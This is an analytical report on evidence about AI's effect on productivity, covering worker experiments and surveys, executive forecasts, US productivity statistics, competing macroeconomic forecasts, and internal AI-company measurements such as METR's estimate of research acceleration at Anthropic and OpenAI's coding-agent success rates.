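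A benchmark would have correctly measured the improvement in the models' own work but poorly predicted what people produced with them. This may depend on the task, since the translators' quality did rise with better models. It may also depend on the interface. Participants used chatbots with few tools, and Merali found no significant gains on tasks that required several steps in other software. Agents that carry out such steps themselves could change both results.

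### Speed gains and value gains in workers' own estimates

Estimated gains are much larger when a study measures only the tasks that people choose to give AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. By these estimates, the staff were about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks, depending on the person. The employee with the largest gain usually ran more than two agents at once.

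METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain. When METR compared estimates on 34 examples, the AI model usually gave longer ones than people did. The transcripts also leave out work that staff did without Claude Code. METR calculates that someone who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, or 2.5 times as much. If they split their day the same way before AI, they would finish that old day's work only 1.6 times as fast.

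Some of the extra work people do with AI is worth little. One employee estimated that, across eight past pull requests, about half of the work, measured by the time it would have taken by hand, would not have been done without AI. These "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI is available, raise the speed gain more than the value gain.

A METR survey from early 2026 asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers, academics and managers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR measured value with three questions, one of which asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

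METR gives an example in which the gain in speed is much larger than the gain in value. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic appears to be 3.9 times as fast. If the website matters little to their research, the value gain is close to zero. A survey that measures only speed will therefore tend to exaggerate what an employer gains.

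The value figures may be too high as well. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is close to the gain that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at about the same time, when they were measurably slower with AI. The respondents did different work, so they may have been right about themselves. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

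METR's own employees reported lower gains than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The survey is better evidence of what enthusiastic users believe than of the typical technical worker's productivity.

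The respondents expected their value gain to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR wants to survey them again, which would show whether they later report the gain they forecast. But a match would show only that their beliefs were consistent. For AI companies that want to know how much AI speeds up their own research, METR recommends asking managers about their staff's value gains instead of asking employees about speed.

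### What executives have seen and what they expect

Company executives report far smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Someone was using AI at 69% of the firms, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee.

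These answers don't show that the average effect was zero. If AI raised productivity by 10% at one firm in ten and did nothing elsewhere, nine in ten executives would correctly report no effect, but the average gain across firms would still be 1%. An executive would also struggle to notice a gain of 1% or 2% in sales per employee, which changes for many other reasons. The question covered three years, and the agents METR's respondents were using in early 2026 had existed for only a small part of that time.

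The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | −0.7% |
| Productivity, US firms only | +2.25% |

The first three figures are consistent, because 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer workers means about 1.5% more output per worker. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are well placed to forecast what will happen at their own companies. Executives know their plans and budgets, but most had seen no effect from AI to base a forecast on, and their plans could change quickly if the technology improves faster than they expect. Because the forecasts are specific and have a date, researchers can check them in about 2029.

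### Why the results differ

A worker who reports being three times as fast and an executive who reports no change may both be right, because the two figures measure different things.

| Evidence | Period of AI use | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | From 2020–2021 | Issues resolved in one job | 15% more per hour |
| Noy and Zhang | About 2023 | Time on assigned writing tasks | 40% less |
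| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | 19% more |
| METR, second trial | Late 2025 | Time on the tasks developers submitted | 4% and 18% less, both uncertain |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early 2026 | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
| METR, survey | Early 2026 | Workers' estimates of their own value | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Three years to the survey | Executives' estimates for whole firms | No productivity effect at 89% |

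A hypothetical firm has 100 equally productive employees, ten of whom are programmers who use AI. Each programmer reports working three times as fast, but some of the extra work is optional, so they estimate that their output is worth 1.4 times as much as before. If they are right, the ten now produce as much as 14 did, and the firm's total output is 4% higher. If they have overestimated the gain in value by a factor of two, total output is 2% higher. Sales per employee rise by that much only if the firm finds buyers for the extra output or employs fewer people. An executive could easily see no effect, even though every programmer had benefited.

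This example shows that the reports can be compatible, but some may still be inaccurate. Self-reports have generally shown larger gains than field experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so part of the gap may reflect real progress in the tools. The cleanest way to separate exaggeration from progress is to collect self-reports and experimental measurements from the same people at the same time. METR knows of only one study that did this, its own trial from early 2025, in which self-reported and measured effects differed by about 40 percentage points. That figure comes from 16 people using tools that are now out of date, so subtracting 40 points from the results of a 2026 survey would be a mistake.

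A randomised experiment with an outcome fixed in advance is still the best evidence of a particular tool's effect on a particular job, provided that people don't hold back tasks or refuse to take part. That condition is becoming harder to meet as more people depend on AI. Researchers could instead randomise improvements to a tool that everyone already has, as Merali did with different models. Fewer people would have a reason to drop out because nobody would have to give up AI. However, such an experiment would measure only how much better one model is than another, not the total effect of AI.

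## National statistics and economic forecasts

National statistics cover the whole economy, including gains that nobody has studied, whereas experiments measure AI's effect on particular tasks and executives can report only on their own firms. But *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) points out that the US national accounts have no line for AI. Economists therefore have to estimate its contribution indirectly. The paper's baseline model suggests that AI raises productivity, but such estimates depend on the model.

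### How statisticians calculate productivity

Labour productivity is real output (output adjusted for price changes) per hour worked. If real output rises by 3% and hours worked by 0.5%, labour productivity rises by about 2.5%.

Firms can raise labour productivity simply by giving each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) subtracts the contribution of that equipment:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital).

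Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is output growth minus the growth in hours worked and in capital, weighted by the shares of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Suppose those shares are 60% and 40%, and output grows by 3%, hours by 0.5% and capital by 4%. TFP growth is then 3 − 0.3 − 1.6 = 1.1%. Labour productivity grows by 2.5%, and the other 1.4 points come from the extra capital per hour of work. Labour productivity could therefore rise during a boom in data-centre investment even if nobody found a better way to produce anything. TFP is the better measure of technology, but it is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in measuring output, hours or capital.

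### The latest US figures

On 5 November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that labour productivity in nonfarm businesses, which make up most of the economy, had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On 8 December, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020, almost entirely because newer data showed more output.

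An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity grew about 1.2% over the three months, revised up from a first estimate of 0.9%. Raising the estimated level of productivity by 0.3% was therefore enough to turn a good quarter into an exceptional one. The same revision raised growth over the whole year only from 2.1% to 2.4%.

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
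|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to the end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity can seem to be booming if one quotes 4.9% or compares 2.3% with the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but 2.3% is also close to the average since 1947.

Revisions can also reach back several years. The December release used new benchmark data on manufacturing output in 2022 and 2023, so figures for the first year after ChatGPT's release were still changing three years later. Official US TFP figures are annual, so they take longer to show a change.

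Higher productivity doesn't necessarily benefit workers. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures don't show whether AI contributed to the fall.

### Why a gain in one sector can disappear in the total

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the economy as a whole. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker usually grows quickly, but the average since 2010 was only 7.68% a year.

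A sector's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked. The information sector has 1.8% of US employment, so if its workers' hours are similar to the average, it contributed about 13.7% × 0.018 = 0.25 percentage points. At its usual pace it would have contributed 0.14 points. The acceleration added about 0.11 points to national growth, less than the revision to a single year's figure. Weighting by output would give a larger contribution, because the sector produces more per worker than average, but it would still be a small part of the total.

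The St. Louis Fed says only that AI-driven gains seem possible. One reason for caution is that the sector includes data centres, which need few workers. Their output per worker can jump when companies install more chips and sell more computing, even if AI hasn't made anyone's work faster. Separate figures for data centres and for software publishers, whose programmers use AI heavily, would show which explanation matters more.

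### Did AI cause the recent pickup?

In a Federal Reserve staff paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter of growth would not overturn their conclusion.

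The main reason to doubt that AI started the recent acceleration in US labour productivity is timing. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) calculates that productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, and AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. People had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the start of the acceleration better. Syverson adds that AI could still be contributing to the faster growth now, even if something else started it.

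Comparing industries is another way to test whether AI is raising productivity, since those that use it most should have improved most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries with higher AI adoption. But adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed to national growth, and a few industries accounted for most of the gains.

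Syverson compared each sector's AI adoption with the change in its contribution to productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. The correlation was positive but weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened the correlation most, because its productivity accelerated sharply despite low adoption. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns against relying on a result that requires leaving out an inconvenient sector.

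The St. Louis Fed's figures are compatible with the staff paper's conclusion. AI could have greatly raised productivity in part of the information sector while adding about a tenth of a percentage point to the national figure.

### Jobs for young workers

The most prominent evidence of an effect on employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records, which covered millions of workers up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them left.

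The 19% gap compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, so it is not the share of exposed workers who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put employment in the exposed occupations at about 89, a fall of 11%.

*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the gap had been 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a 16% decline, but that estimate controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

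The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for remote work and exposure to interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and part of it appeared before generative AI. The researchers therefore describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the government's monthly household survey. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The group's unemployment rate that summer was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people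 without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. Household surveys also include far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so they could miss a modest effect.

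There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Baily and colleagues cite evidence that growth in demand for programmers slowed noticeably after ChatGPT's release. But an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), and Highfill and Samuels's baseline model associates AI with a shift towards younger, less educated workers.

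### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. US productivity growth later rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, then slowed again.

Electricity had followed a similar course. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) describes how factories at first kept the layout of water-powered mills, in which one long rotating shaft drove all the machines. In the 1910s, wiring and small motors let each machine run on its own, so firms could rearrange their factories around the flow of work. Large productivity gains came roughly thirty years after the original invention.

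Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any benefit, and statisticians mostly don't count the result as output. When employees spend time redesigning how the firm works, the national accounts record the cost but usually no new asset, whereas they would record an investment if the employees spent the same time building an office. As a result, measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock call the productivity J-curve.

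A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of goods a year. In the second year, ten of them reorganise the firm around AI instead, and this work is worth as much as the goods they would have made. In the third year, the ten return to production and the 100 workers make 115 units.

| Year | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
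|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Third | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, while true productivity stays level and then rises by 15%. In the third year, TFP figures also leave the reorganisation out of the firm's capital, so all of its benefit looks like better technology, even though the firm paid for it the year before.

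Syverson reports that for earlier technologies, statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, and the total error could exceed 10% of productivity. Flat productivity statistics therefore don't rule out that AI is already having an effect.

### How to tell a delay from no effect

Past technologies offer little guidance on how long AI's effects might take to appear, because any estimate depends on when one starts counting. Aghion and Bunel apply a thirty-year delay starting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect gains from AI within a few years. Counting the same thirty years from ChatGPT's release would put those gains in the 2050s.

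If hidden investment explains the delay, firms should already be making that investment. Surveys could measure how many hours employees spend learning to use AI and redesigning work around it. In the example above, measured productivity fell by 10% only because a tenth of the workforce was reorganising the firm. If firms that use AI spend only 1% of their hours this way, hidden investment can explain a shortfall in measured productivity of only about 1%.

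If AI's effect on productivity is delayed, it should also appear first at the firms that adopted AI earliest. Firms that adopted AI and reorganised in 2023 should pull ahead of similar firms that did so in 2026. If the early adopters' output per hour is no higher after five or six years, the better explanation is that AI has had no effect. Researchers would also need to check that output per hour followed similar trends in both groups before 2023, because well-managed firms may adopt AI first and grow faster anyway.

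Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports a $400 bet on productivity growth in the 2020s between Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, whose work on American growth was central to the stagnation debate. Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year. It has averaged 2.3% so far, so he would still win if it slowed to about 0.8% for the rest of the decade. But much of that lead dates from before firms used generative AI widely, so the bet tests a forecast about productivity rather than about AI.

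### Why two forecasts differ tenfold

Two of the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use the same formula. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* predicts that AI will raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is 6.8%. Both multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the cost saving there, an approach based on Hulten's theorem, and split each of these factors in two:

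TFP gain over ten years = *E* × *P* × *S* × *L*.

*E* is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, and *P* is the share of those tasks for which using AI is profitable. *S* is the saving in labour costs on the affected tasks. *L* is labour's share of the value produced in exposed work, which the formula needs because AI is assumed to save only labour costs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side. With Acemoglu's, the formula gives

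0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

With Aghion and Bunel's, it gives

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.0684, or 6.8%.

The last column below shows what happens to Acemoglu's forecast when only one input changes to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after changing only this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP (*E*) | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
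| Profitable share (*P*) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Cost saving (*S*) | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labour share (*L*) | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits inputs that are multiplied together, exposure accounts for 47% of the gap, profitability for 33%, the cost saving for 17% and the labour share for 3%. The labour shares differ partly because Aghion and Bunel used the one from an early draft by Acemoglu, which forecast a gain of 0.71%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

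Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities each occupation requires. The 60% figure is probably too high for the formula, because a job that depends on exposed abilities can still contain many tasks that AI can't do. The study also didn't weight its estimate by GDP. On the other hand, the task ratings date from 2023, so they don't reflect what later agents can do.

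The evidence on profitability favours Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated the share of tasks worth automating at the prices of the time, but he applies it to the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. Most later estimates show AI prices falling faster than 22% a year, though cheaper computing doesn't reduce the cost of checking AI's work or fitting it into a firm's systems.

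Both estimates of the cost saving come from early experiments. Acemoglu averages the results for customer support and writing, and Aghion and Bunel also include a large gain from a short programming task. Acemoglu argues that even his estimate of 0.66% may be too high, because these tasks were easy for AI to learn and later ones will depend more on context and judgement. But the formula omits new products and faster research, which could make the total much larger. Aghion and Bunel note that a lack of competition among the companies that control data and computing could make it smaller.

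Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year when they vary all the inputs within ranges they consider plausible. A separate estimate, based on the productivity booms that followed electricity and information technology, gives 0.8 to 1.3 points. The MIT Stone Center also lists three 2026 scenarios by Anton Korinek and colleagues, which use a similar formula and range from 0.12 points a year to 2.10 points in an extreme case where AI affects half of all tasks.

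Because the range is so wide, the formula is more useful for locating disagreements than for making predictions. Someone who rejects a forecast can say which input they dispute, and researchers can measure most of the inputs years before any effect on TFP appears.

### When national data could settle the question

National statistics can show whether productivity growth has changed, but smaller changes take longer to detect. Suppose growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year around a known trend. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 1/√*n* points. An increase is distinguishable from chance when it is about twice the standard error, which takes about (2 / increase)² years, with the increase measured in percentage points.

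| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | More than 800 |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 0.51 points | 15 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central estimate | 0.68 points | 9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2.10 points | 1 |

The real delays would be longer, because nobody knows exactly what the trend would have been without AI and the first figures are subject to revision. If Acemoglu is right, national data will never confirm it, though they could disprove much larger forecasts. An effect of the size Aghion and Bunel expect would become clear only in the 2030s. Growth has already risen by about 0.7 percentage points since the 2010s, almost exactly their central estimate, but most of the rise seems to have other causes, so it doesn't confirm their forecast.

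An extreme acceleration in growth would be visible within a year or two. Syverson notes that some enthusiasts predict AI will add 5 to 10 percentage points a year to growth, far more than any earlier technology did, but the figures up to the third quarter of 2026 show nothing like that. To detect smaller effects, researchers will need records that link each firm's AI use to its output, hours and hiring. They could also use these records to determine whether AI was the cause, which they can't do with national totals, however long they wait.

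## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones, so each company has both a model's test scores and records of the work the model did. The outcome of interest is the speed of research. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed some internal figures, which allow a closer comparison of capability with real use than surveys or national statistics do. But AI research involves a lot of programming, and the people who do it know the models unusually well, so the results may not carry over to other work.

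### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the access METR had. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

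METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On those estimates, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period. METR thinks other factors probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025.

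Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also redacted. The 80% is therefore expert testimony from people with unusual access, and nobody else can reproduce it.

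The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about 2. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models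 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Given this uncertainty, a company should say in advance whether crossing the threshold requires its central estimate to reach 2 or only the upper end of its range.

### How the estimate depends on the models included

The main public evidence for the doubling is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few scores link the internal index to Epoch's public data, so numbers from the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

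To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR's ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. The ratio changes considerably with the choice of models and the shape of the fitted line.

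| Models and method | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| Redrawn graph with a jump at Claude Mythos | 1.63 |
| The same, with the slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

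METR offers two explanations for the lower ratio when all developers are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The last two rows come from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong that presents several versions of METR's graph redrawn by Claude. The redrawn graphs allow for a sudden jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the more capable Mythos family. Such a jump can look like faster progress. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10 at once. The company gains 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, but only 15 the next. If its progress had permanently sped up to 25 points a year, it would gain 25 in both years.

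Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the scores of the public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising faster than before. dprkay agrees that METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but finds that a jump combined with a moderately steeper slope fits well. Without the Mythos models, the recent slope is 34.8 points a year, which is faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so at least one of the slopes must be temporary. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have been using Mythos to train the smaller models, which would let them catch up for a while.

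Even a real change in slope may not come from AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the forum writer nostalgebraist points out that this break occurred at OpenAI and not at Anthropic. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the overall frontier didn't speed up twice, to four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

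This is a serious alternative to METR's account. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can also change what it spends its compute on. The redacted evidence may rule out this alternative. The public evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, but the claim that AI caused most of it rests mainly on METR's judgement.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

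A doubling in the pace of progress would require a much larger gain in research labour, as Cotra shows with a simple model. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which let a company get more from the same compute. In growth rates,

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth from better methods.

Suppose better methods and growth in training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double total progress from 2 units to 4 while compute still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods originally contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.

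Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output rises with the square root of labour and the square root of experiment compute. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experiment compute then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly, so she estimates that it takes roughly 10 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

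The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's trial with software developers showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed, and the 10 depends on how well labour can replace compute. Cotra's formula uses an elasticity of substitution of 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort in software. With that value, even unlimited labour would improve methods only 1.26 times as fast, so AI could not cause a true doubling without more experiment compute. Nobody has published a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, and it affects the answer more than any uncertainty in the staff's reports.

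### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measures its coding agents' success. An AI classifier reads the records of coding-agent sessions and judges whether the agent completed the task. The length of each task is an estimate of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

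In the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported how often agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from placing the bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing the kind of curve METR uses for time horizons through the two success rates.

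| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough because each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside both bands. They still show how much the growth depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while at 80% it hardly grew. The October curve is flatter, meaning that success had come to depend less on task length.

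Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A single time horizon doesn't show this difference. Researchers also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hold success rates down even if the agents were getting better at every kind of task.

### Are METR's horizons 33 times too long?

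In the essay that called METR's chart misleading, Naam compared such horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal records. He found that at 80% success, the METR horizons predicted for the companies' models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Another comparison uses the 26.7-hour horizon predicted for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam takes Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 13 October.

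Naam's internal figure of 12 minutes looks reasonable because it is close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's two bands. The ratio seems less sound because the two horizons it compares measure different things.

| | Predicted METR horizon | OpenAI's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with clear instructions | Whatever researchers gave the agents |
| Human time | Timed or estimated, mostly for people new to the project | Estimated |
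| Who judges success | Mostly an automatic scoring program | An AI classifier reading the session |
| Source of the horizon | Predicted from a capability index | Calculated from success rates on real work |

Naam predicted these models' horizons by converting their Epoch index scores into hours, rather than using horizons measured by METR, and this introduces another error. The relationship between score and horizon is exponential, so small errors grow. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted for 50% horizons, an error of 0.2 in a model's capability, less than half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, changes the predicted horizon by a factor of two. ErnestScribbler found that errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could shift METR's horizons by a similar factor.

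Real work also includes requests that no agent could complete, for instance because a file is missing or the researcher changes their mind. Suppose 15% of requests are like this, and a model succeeds on the rest at the rates in the earlier example of a four-hour horizon. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it must complete 94% of the possible ones, and it does so only when they take 15 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon therefore falls from one hour to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from four hours to 2.8 hours. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

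Comparing the horizons at 80% therefore makes the gap look larger. In OpenAI's October data, the 50% horizon is about eight times the 80% horizon, compared with four times in the earlier example. If the METR horizons followed the example's curve, comparing at 50% would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 16.

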